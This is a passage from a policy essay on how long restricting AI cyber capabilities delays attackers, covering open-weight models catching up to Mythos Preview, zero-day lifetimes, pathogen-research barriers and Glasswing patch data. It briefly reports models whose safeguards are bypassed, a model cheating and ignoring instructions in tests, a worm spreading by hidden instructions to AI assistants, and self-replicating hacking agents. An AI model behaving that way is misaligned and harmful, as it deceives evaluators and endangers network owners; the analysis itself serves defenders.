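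Within weeks, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered probably the most capable open-weight model for security work when it came out, scored 24%. The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

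Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit. It did not reach the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20. On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American leaders, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer confined to a few closed models.

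### GLM-5.3 and the end of the head start

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview was announced. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They had found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, was slightly more cautious, describing GLM-5.3 as near Mythos Preview rather than equal to it.

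Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to present a rival's unguarded model as dangerous. But in reporting the finding, Anthropic also had to admit that its head start had ended sooner than it expected. In June it predicted that many companies would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months, and one came close in less than three months.

GLM-5.3 was further behind on other tests. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double that of GLM-5.3's predecessor, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). That is well below the 76.2% that the best American models had averaged in July. The headline refers to a different benchmark, CyberGym, on which GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 by 84.5% to 83.8%. Epoch AI regards CyberGym as essentially saturated, because the best models are already close to the highest possible score, so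 a lead of less than one point means little.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes some of this behavior as cheating, so testers have good reason to check how a model reached its score.

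Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's security index at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, closed models reached that level in January or February, before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI has found that open-weight models have been about four months behind on general ability, on average, since January.

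These estimates can be checked against a simple forecast. Suppose that open-weight models trail the general trend by four to seven months, as AISI measured. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so they should match it

7 + 4 = 11 to 7 + 7 = 14 months

after April 2026, which means between March and June 2027. With Epoch AI's full range of 3 to 13 months, the forecast runs from November 2026 to the end of 2027. Barry's figure fits this forecast, since GLM-5.3 was still short of Mythos Preview on the index as a whole. Anthropic's tests do not fit it, because GLM-5.3 came close on exploit building after only four months. The likeliest explanation is that open-weight developers caught up faster on that skill than on long attacks that need planning.

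The exploit result matters more to defenders, because an attacker can use GLM-5.3 in place of Mythos Preview if it is good enough for the intended attack, even if it is less capable. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built exploits that compromised six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each.

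### Worms and attack agents built without the Toronto code

Nobody has publicly rebuilt the Toronto worm in the six months since its makers described it and withheld the code. But others have built related programs without that code.

The earliest well-known AI worm was Morris II, which Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton described in March 2024. It spreads through hidden instructions in emails that AI assistants read and pass on. It has little in common with the Toronto worm because it does not break into machines. The agents in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* come closer, because they broke into a machine and copied themselves onto it. This repeats the finding that open-weight models can do so, but the agents do not match the capability of the Toronto worm, which also found its own targets.

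Attack agents that don't copy themselves have been freely available for longer. In 2023, researchers published PentestGPT, which helps plan and carry out penetration tests. In 2025, a security company released CAI, a toolkit for building such agents. Later that year, the security company Check Point reported that people on hacker forums were discussing using HexStrike AI, another free tool, to attack newly disclosed flaws in Citrix products. Someone who wanted to build a worm could start from one of these tools and add code to copy the program and coordinate the copies.

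Real attackers have also built their own scaffolds. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state built a system around Anthropic's own coding agent, mostly from unsophisticated open-source tools, and used it against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, nine months before the Toronto paper. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the model's results because it invented some of them. Anthropic could see and stop the campaign because the group used a hosted model.

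It is therefore hard to name anyone the Toronto team's decision has delayed. Skilled groups could build an attack agent without the code, and unskilled ones could download a simpler tool. The people most likely to have been held back are those in between, who could run a finished worm but not solve the engineering problems that the team left out of its paper. They are also the least likely to publish anything that would show they were delayed.

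Stronger models will probably make the withheld scaffold less valuable, but more slowly than the figures for leading open-weight models suggest. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on the single processor that the worm's model uses. Someone rebuilding the worm would have to wait for small models to improve or run the model on a central server, which would give up one of the worm's main advantages.

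### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also publish a model but leave certain data out of its training, hoping the model never learns the dangerous skill. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, a DNA model it released openly in February 2025. It left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and as a result Evo 2 did poorly on them.

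Later that year James Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. The new version was better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen. It could also pick out variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity, but only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.6 where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. So the training restored some of the missing ability, but too little to be of much practical use. The experiment was possible because the genomes are public, so anyone who downloads the model can still get the data left out of its training.

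Filtering has been harder to undo in language models. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training, and the filtered models resisted relearning the material even when trained on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. But the models could use the missing information when a user supplied it in the prompt, so filtering protects less against an attacker who already has the right documents.

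Moonshot tried the same approach with hacking. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general programming tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) compares the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each model had up to three attempts to build a working exploit for each of a set of recent flaws in programs such as Linux. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of them and the released version on 81.0%.

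The filter raised the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, so the model still succeeded at 81%. It also remained better at these tasks than Kimi K3, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A model apparently learns much of what it needs to write exploits from ordinary programming data, so a developer cannot remove that skill without also making the model worse at programming.

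Moonshot's release rule may delay attackers more than its filter does. The company says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer followed such a rule, defenders could count on a minimum interval between a closed model's release and the release of open weights that match it. Neither Anthropic nor CAISI mentions a similar promise from Z.ai.

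### How many months restriction has bought

The times below run from the first public description of each artifact to the first public substitute.

| Artifact or ability | Substitute | Time | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | Gokaslan and Cohen's model | 6 months | Same size, similar performance |
| Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws | Models already on sale or free to download | None | Good for some flaws, with many false alarms |
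| Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, on a hosted service | GPT-5.5 | Under 1 month | Clearly weaker |
| The same ability, with open weights | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | Close on exploits, weaker in long attacks |
| The Toronto worm | None known | At least 6 months | Simpler attack agents came earlier |
| Evo 2's missing knowledge of human viruses | Black and colleagues' version | Under 1 year | Partial and weak |

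These dates can only overstate how long restriction lasted, because a government or criminal group may have had a substitute earlier without disclosing it. They also don't show how much of the delay restriction caused. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April while keeping its parameters on its own servers, Z.ai would presumably have needed about as long to build GLM-5.3. It might have needed less time, because wider access would have created more chances to collect the model's answers and train on them.

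Open-weight models took four to seven months to match closed models that were on general sale, and about four months to come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. This comparison gives no sign that vetting slowed open-weight developers, but it is only one case, and an imperfect one, because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead. For about four months, Anthropic's restriction did limit people it had not approved to models that were worse at building exploits.

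A better estimate would need a list of restricted artifacts, each added when it was announced, with a test and a pass mark fixed in advance. AISI already has suitable private tests and could run them on each new open-weight model, with the same budget and a serious effort to get its best performance. Artifacts that nobody has matched should stay on the list, because leaving them out would make replication look faster than it is. The Toronto worm, for example, would count as "more than six months so far". The list should also include capable models that their developers put on general sale. If open-weight developers typically took five months to match those and eight to match restricted models that were equally far ahead, three months would be a fair estimate of the delay that restriction had added.

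## How long exploits and pathogen research stay out of reach

Open-weight developers took about four months to nearly match Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. A single zero-day exploit can stay secret for much longer. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimates that one private group's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before an outsider found and published the flaw. Some pathogen research has stayed hard to use for even longer, although it was never secret. The full genome of the 1918 influenza virus has been public since 2005, and no misuse of it is publicly known.

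### The life of a zero-day

Ablon and Bogart worked for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They studied a group they call BUSBY to hide its identity. BUSBY made exploits that governments used, and some of its researchers had worked for governments. It gave Ablon and Bogart data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, leaving out 20 to 30 that were still too sensitive.

The lifetime estimates come from 127 exploits with a known discovery date whose flaws were either still secret or already public. They were calculated with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Half of the exploits had lost their secrecy after 5.07 years. A quarter lost it within about 18 months, and another quarter kept it for more than nine and a half years. The average of 6.9 years is less certain, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years,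 because it depends on guessing how long the exploits that were still secret would stay that way.

Ablon and Bogart also checked whether the type of flaw, the platform or the openness of the source code predicted a long life. None clearly did, though the sample may have been too small to reveal a pattern. Someone holding several zero-days therefore has little idea which will last.

Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells zero-days, put the average nearer one year and the maximum at three, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. He may have been counting something slightly different, because an exploit can stop working on current software while it is still secret. This happens when programmers happen to rewrite the faulty code, as they had for 21 of BUSBY's 207 exploits. The researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed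 thought most exploits stopped working this way. Such an exploit still works on old versions, but it is no use to a customer whose target is up to date.

### Two estimates of rediscovery

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a figure more than twice as high. They examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, and found that 12.7% had been reported independently by at least two parties. The share ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android.

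Much of the difference comes from the samples. BUSBY kept flaws that were good enough for spying, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported to the software's makers, often for a reward. Many people look for flaws in popular browsers to earn rewards, so two of them are likely to find the same one. The studies also used different counting rules, since a BUSBY exploit had to become public to count, while Herr and colleagues counted any second report that arrived before the fix.

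Both methods miss some rediscoveries. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the rate at which zero-days become public doesn't quite measure what critics of government stockpiles worry about. If a foreign spy agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the discovery would not appear in the data. Record-keeping is also poor. Google and a Finnish company found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only Google's researcher.

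If outsiders find a share *r* of the remaining secret flaws every year, the share still secret after *t* years is

(1 − *r*)ᵗ.

| Yearly rate of rediscovery | Secret after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time until half are found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (BUSBY's exploits) | 94% | 74% | 55% | 11.7 years |
| 12.7% (the four products together) | 87% | 51% | 26% | 5.1 years |
| 21.9% (Android) | 78% | 29% | 8% | 2.8 years |

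The first row does not fit BUSBY's own record. At 5.76% a year, 74% of exploits would still be secret after five years, but only about half were. The median life of 5.07 years implies a rate of about 13% a year. This is almost the same as the overall figure from Herr and colleagues, though the match is partly luck because they measured something else. The 5.76% is the median of the yearly figures, so it gives little weight to years with high rates. It apparently also counts exploits whose fate was unclear or whose flaw had disappeared when the code was rewritten. For planning, 13% is probably the better number.

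The formula also assumes a steady rate of rediscovery, which is doubtful. For Android, 13.9% of flaws had a second report within a month, where a steady rate of 21.9% a year would give only 2%. Some of this early excess is an artefact, because people stop reporting a flaw once it has a fix. But if it is even partly real, the risk of rediscovery is highest in a secret's first weeks, and a flaw that stays secret beyond them may last longer than the table suggests.

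### Whether AI has raised the rate

Both studies predate AI tools that find flaws. In 2026 several open-source projects began to receive reports of the same flaw from different people at nearly the same time. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, reported in April that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws while they were still under embargo. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are now reported more than once.

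In a May post carried by GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, complained of "enormous duplication" from people running the same tools. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* now requires anyone who finds a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The finder should still withhold the code that triggers the bug.

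When different users find the same bug, it is more likely that similar tools noticed the same thing in the same code than that the models leaked secrets from one user to another. The PHP flaw that Calif and OpenAI both reported on 11 August fits this explanation. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that the developer Greg Dahlman thought such leaks unlikely, because embargoes last at most 14 days, far less than the time it takes to train a new model.

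The one-third figure from Samba is one developer's rough impression, not a yearly rate. It resembles the measure Herr and colleagues used, the share of flaws reported twice before a fix, but is well above their 12.7%. If a third of secret flaws were found each year, half would be found within about 20 months and 13% would still be secret after five years.

Different models' findings overlap much less. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same code from three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 possible flaws remained. All three models found one of these, two models found 20, and only one model found each of the other 100. This low overlap seems to favor secrecy, but 17% of the possible flaws were still found by more than one of just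 three models, and thousands of people run these models, many of them more than once.

Some flaws are also much harder to rediscover than others. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten small or cheap models could find real flaws that AI had already found. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP programs, while nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C, the language of most operating systems. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three other models each had 18 attempts to find flaws linked to Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once and the open-weight Kimi K2 never.

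A zero-day found by a model on general sale will probably become known quickly. One that only a restricted model can find may stay secret until outsiders get a comparable model, and many such zero-days could then become known at once. Restricting the model protects all the exploits built with it, for months rather than years.

The current rush may not last. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chrome and Firefox, found that discovering and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find more. Once maintainers have fixed the flaws that common tools can find, the remaining ones could stay secret for longer, at least until the tools improve. Nobody seems to have repeated the count by Herr and colleagues on reports from 2026, which would be the simplest way to measure how much the rate has changed.

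### Why a published genome is not yet a virus

The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 million people. A team led by Jeffery Taubenberger at the US Armed Forces Institute of Pathology sequenced its genome from preserved tissue and published the last part in October 2005. The same week, a team led by Terrence Tumpey at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that it had rebuilt the live virus. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which later struggled with the H5N1 papers, supported publication. The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy argued in the *New York Times* that putting the genome in a public database was extremely foolish.

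Anyone can read the sequence, but making a virus from it takes money, suitable materials, a working laboratory and people who can do the work without infecting themselves. Much of their skill is tacit, meaning they learned it by practice and cannot fully write it down. An experienced biologist may notice that an experiment is going wrong well before a beginner would, and know from past failures what to try next.

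Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists, argues that this kind of knowledge is hard to pass on. Soviet plants had trouble repeating one another's work from documents alone, even with state money. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and ample money, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have hurt anyone. Lack of skill was only part of the reason, since the anthrax it released was a harmless vaccine strain.

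Publication helped other experts. By January 2007, a team working in Winnipeg had published experiments on monkeys with a rebuilt 1918 flu virus. The remaining barriers were therefore low for a well-equipped group of flu specialists but high for almost everybody else.

### Horsepox and the falling cost

In 2002, scientists in New York announced that they had made poliovirus from its published sequence of about 7,500 genetic letters. The work took them roughly three years. David Evans and Ryan Noyce at the University of Alberta later rebuilt horsepox, whose genome is about 28 times as long, in around six months for about $100,000. Their work became widely known in July 2017, and *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018.

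Horsepox is not known to harm people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination eradicated in the 1970s. Evans said he had partly wanted to settle whether anyone could rebuild a poxvirus. Critics replied that demonstrating this and publishing the method made smallpox easier to obtain for anyone who wanted it. A World Health Organization committee took the achievement seriously and noted that it had not required exceptional skill or much money or time.

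That judgement supports people who think tacit skill is overrated. They point out that commercial kits, machines and service companies now do work that once needed a specialist, and that a student can learn much from videos. The Soviet programme is also a poor guide, because its secrecy kept scientists from talking to people who could have helped them. On this view, written information gets more useful every year as products that anyone can buy replace more of the skill.

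But Evans had spent much of his career on poxviruses, so work that seemed routine in his laboratory might have been too hard for a newcomer. The research organisation Active Site ran a better test in the summer of 2025, when it gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks typical of work with viruses. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core sequence, against about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and today's models are much stronger, so the result may already be out of date. Still, it shows that good written advice was not enough for most beginners at that time.

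Making DNA has become much cheaper since 2002, but the need for hands-on laboratory skill has apparently fallen less. Regulators also have a physical product to control, and companies that make DNA can refuse a suspicious order even when the sequence is public.

### Why software has fewer barriers left

A finished attack program replaces most of the skill needed for an attack. Somebody who obtained the Toronto worm would need one high-end graphics processor and an open-weight model, both legal to buy or download. Several barriers remained for the 1918 virus after the information became public. Withholding the code provides most of the protection against the worm, so a leak or a good substitute would remove nearly all of that protection. A list of attack prompts requires even less from its user.

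Artifacts that need expert tuning or expensive models fall in between. The small model that Riegler and colleagues tested found almost nothing without their hand-made pipeline, and the largest open-weight models need far more hardware than most people own. These barriers resemble the biological ones but are easier to overcome. An attacker can rent processors by the hour, and the rental company may see only that a customer is running a language model. It has nothing like a DNA order to check against a list of known threats.

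Biology and software differ less than this suggests, because writing exploits also takes tacit skill. BUSBY's professionals took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had already found into a dependable exploit, and the slowest took 955 days. One of the slow exploits kept working in the laboratory but failing outside it, a problem familiar to biologists. Models like GLM-5.3 can now do much of the work of writing exploits, but no machine yet does as much of the work at a laboratory bench.

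The biological record is also hard to interpret, because the absence of deliberate epidemics since 2005 may be due as much to a lack of attempts as to the difficulty of the work. Criminals make money from hacking every day, but hardly anyone gains from starting an epidemic that could reach their own family. Many people also have some immunity to the 1918 virus from its later relatives, which makes it a less attractive weapon than it seems.

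An exploit also loses value as people install the fix, while a published genome stays the same and gets cheaper to use. An attack agent is more like the genome, because no single fix disables it and the hardware to run it keeps getting cheaper.

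## Who gains from the delay

A delay helps defenders only if they finish something useful before attackers get a substitute. Claude Mythos Preview gave about 50 organisations a lead of roughly four months in building exploits over anyone relying on open-weight models. They found very many flaws in that time, but how many they fixed is much less clear. Most of the world's defenders were not among those organisations.

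### When restriction favours attackers

Restriction delays only people who have no other way to get the capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute. They might steal the restricted model, train another on its answers or use a foreign one. Ordinary defenders, such as a hospital's IT staff or the volunteers behind an open-source project, also look for a substitute but have less money. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

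Sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each find a substitute at a random time. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of *s* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*, their average waits are 1 ÷ *s* and 1 ÷ *d* years. Commey's example uses *s* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.70, so attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

The model then adds up the time each group has the capability, counting later years for less than earlier ones. With Commey's discount rate of *r* = 0.35 a year, someone who had the capability from the first day and kept it for ever would have 1 ÷ *r*, or about 2.86 discounted years. Attackers who must wait for a substitute have, on average,

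*s* ÷ (*r* × (*s* + *r*)).

This gives attackers 2.09 discounted years of access, and replacing *s* with *d* gives defenders 1.90. Discounted access time always rises with the rate of acquiring substitutes, so attackers get more of it than defenders under restriction exactly when attackers acquire substitutes faster.

Publishing the model on the first day would give defenders and sophisticated attackers the full 2.86 years of access. Defenders would gain 0.95 years and sophisticated attackers 0.77, which taken alone favors release. But opportunistic attackers, who had almost no access under restriction, would gain nearly all of the 2.86 years. Commey also adds a one-time loss because nobody can recall published parameters. If the harm from opportunistic attackers or the irreversible loss is large enough, restriction is better, however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

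Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the model with safeguards, which skilled attackers can remove but casual ones may not, was best in 43.6% of them. Giving chosen defenders access first and publishing later was best in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3%, and publishing with few safeguards in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Permanent restriction was best in 32.3% of combinations with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones. Commey's analysis is therefore more useful for working out what to measure than for choosing a policy.

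### The chance of a useful head start

Suppose that chosen defenders get a model now and the public gets it after *w* years. Having the model protects nobody until the defenders have used it to fix something, which they do at a rate of *m* per year. The chance that a typical defender deploys protection before both the attackers' substitute and the public release is

*P* = *m* ÷ (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e⁻⁽ᵐ⁺ˢ⁾ʷ).

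The fraction is the chance that the defender finishes before the attackers if the race has no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the public release.

If defenders take three months on average (*m* = 4) and the window lasts half a year (*w* = 0.5), the chance is about 0.74 with Commey's *s* = 0.95. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months. If attackers get a substitute in five months on average (*s* = 2.4), the chance falls to about 0.60. The table shows the chance for a half-year window when defenders are faster or slower.

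| Defenders' average time to deploy protection | Attackers need about 13 months | Attackers need 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 93% | 83% |
| 3 months | 74% | 60% |
| 1 year | 32% | 24% |

Defenders' speed matters far more here than the length of the window. If attackers need an average of five months to get a substitute and defenders need three to prepare, extending the window from six months to two years raises the defenders' chance of finishing first only from 60% to about 62%, because attackers usually have their substitute by then. Cutting the defenders' time to one month raises it to 83%. Commey therefore recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems.

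The formula leaves out fixes that don't work and leaks from the chosen recipients. Adding the leak rate to *s* roughly corrects for the leaks. For example, 50 recipients with a 1% chance each of leaking in a year would average half a leak a year, which lowers the 60% to 56% if every leak reaches a serious attacker.

Who gains from the delay also depends on which ability attackers need. Public models could already find many flaws, so Mythos Preview's users had no head start on those. Their lead was in building exploits, which helps defenders less directly, by showing them which flaws are real and which to fix first.

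### What Glasswing found and what people fixed

In May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in about a month. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

The total has since grown a great deal. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software up to October. People had so far rated more than 33,000 of them as serious. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate could be too high, since partners with a lot to report may have been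 more likely to answer.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that they can measure only the open-source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly find and fix flaws in their own products. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the early data suspicious and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for it.

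Anthropic publishes a dashboard that tracks flaws in open-source software from discovery to repair. Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of its figures for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | No comparable figure | 6,376 |
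| Confirmed as real | No comparable figure | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | No comparable figure | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 skipped outside review and went straight to maintainers, so some may be false alarms. The other 1,862 were confirmed flaws that reached maintainers through the reviewing firms. Some of the remaining confirmed flaws were duplicates, but Anthropic says many were still waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them.

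By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. On 22 May, 1,499 reported flaws had no patch, and over the next five months or so maintainers patched 532 more. On the generous assumption that all 532 came from those 1,499 and none from the thousands that Anthropic reported later, maintainers would have fixed about 35% of the older flaws, which implies a rate of roughly *m* = 1 a year. With a half-year window and attackers at five months, the formula gives a 24% chance of a useful head start.

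The true rate would be higher if Anthropic missed some patches, or if many of the unreviewed reports described flaws that did not exist. It would be lower if it counted only patches that users had installed. Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only the 75 serious flaws that maintainers had patched by then, out of 530 reported to them.

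Eleven weeks after GLM-5.3 came out in mid-August, only 629 open-source patches were known. Companies that fix their own code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, and the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release.

### The dispute over 217 fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much lower count, 217 fixes among nearly 38,000 findings, and called the result a staggering failure. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, took the 217 from Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger reveals the details of each flaw only when its disclosure period ends, so a recently patched flaw may not yet appear there as fixed. This probably explains much of the difference from 629. Comparing fixes with all findings is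 also unfair to maintainers, because nobody has told them about most of the findings. Cornelißen likewise judged part of the criticism sound and part a misreading.

VulnCheck's doubts about quality are harder to dismiss. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers can be much stricter. The curl project received 34 reports from a new Anthropic service that sends findings without human review. It rejected 19, accepted six as low-severity flaws and was still assessing nine. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects would probably accept a larger share.

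The ledger listed 2 duplicates in early September and more than 1,650 two months later. Anthropic updates it in large batches, so the rise may partly reflect late record-keeping. Still, the duplicates show that other people were finding many of the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. Those people reported the flaws, but others may have found them and kept quiet.

VulnCheck also tracked 442 catalogued flaws that it attributes to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. It takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number exploited would be about as low if users had installed the fixes in time, so it is weak evidence of whether the flaws were dangerous.

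### The model or the free credits

Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the programme's $100 million in free credits would buy 4 trillion input tokens. Organisations that suddenly spend this much looking for flaws will find more of them with almost any good model.

The best evidence for the model itself comes from Mozilla. Using Mythos Preview, it found 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The two programs are similar, but a fair comparison would also need to hold spending constant. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS, Mythos Preview cost roughly five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, so the same money would have bought about five times as much searching with the older model.

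Other results support the spending explanation. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, so the result did not come from Mythos Preview alone. Anthropic's customers used the generally available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

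That advantage could matter more than it seems, because there are now more flaws than people have time to check and repair. But no published data separates the effect of the model from the effect of the money. If most of the benefit came from the money, Anthropic could have achieved much of it by giving far more defenders credits for its public models, without giving attackers anything new.

### Why a fix can hurt people who don't install it

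Users who install a published fix quickly are safer, but those who update slowly are left with a flaw that many more people know about, because attackers can learn about it from the fix. Models that can turn such fixes into exploits, as GLM-5.3 can, increase the risk to users who update slowly.

IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. The fall is probably real but smaller than it appears, because the average for recent flaws can include only those that attackers have already exploited. A flaw disclosed this spring that attackers first use in 2028 will not raise the average until then.

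Operators of critical infrastructure are among the slowest to update their software. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations by the security company TXOne Networks, only 15% patched their industrial systems monthly or more often. About half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about half worried about stopping operations. A hospital or water utility that patches slowly gains little when a large software maker publishes a hundred extra fixes. It may even be worse off for a while, unless somebody helps it install them or puts other protection in front of its old systems.

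### The defenders left out

IAPS noted that Glasswing's first partners were mostly information technology companies and that the programme appeared to exclude Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make the equipment that controls power stations and factories. Their products often run for decades, and some have no developer left to patch them. IAPS wanted the US government's national laboratories to run a separate programme like Glasswing for this equipment.

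It also raised concerns about open-source maintainers. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at launch, compared with $100 million in credits that went mainly to large companies but also to some open-source groups. An independent researcher would be unlikely to spend thousands of dollars running a model for a project that pays nothing for reports, and could earn more by selling a serious flaw to a broker.

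Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and a few asked it to disclose flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches. Overloaded volunteers need a tested patch attached to each report, or money to pay someone to write one, more than they need access to a stronger model. The United States has begun a related effort called Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse announced in July that checks AI-assisted findings and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. The announcement included no figures on repairs.

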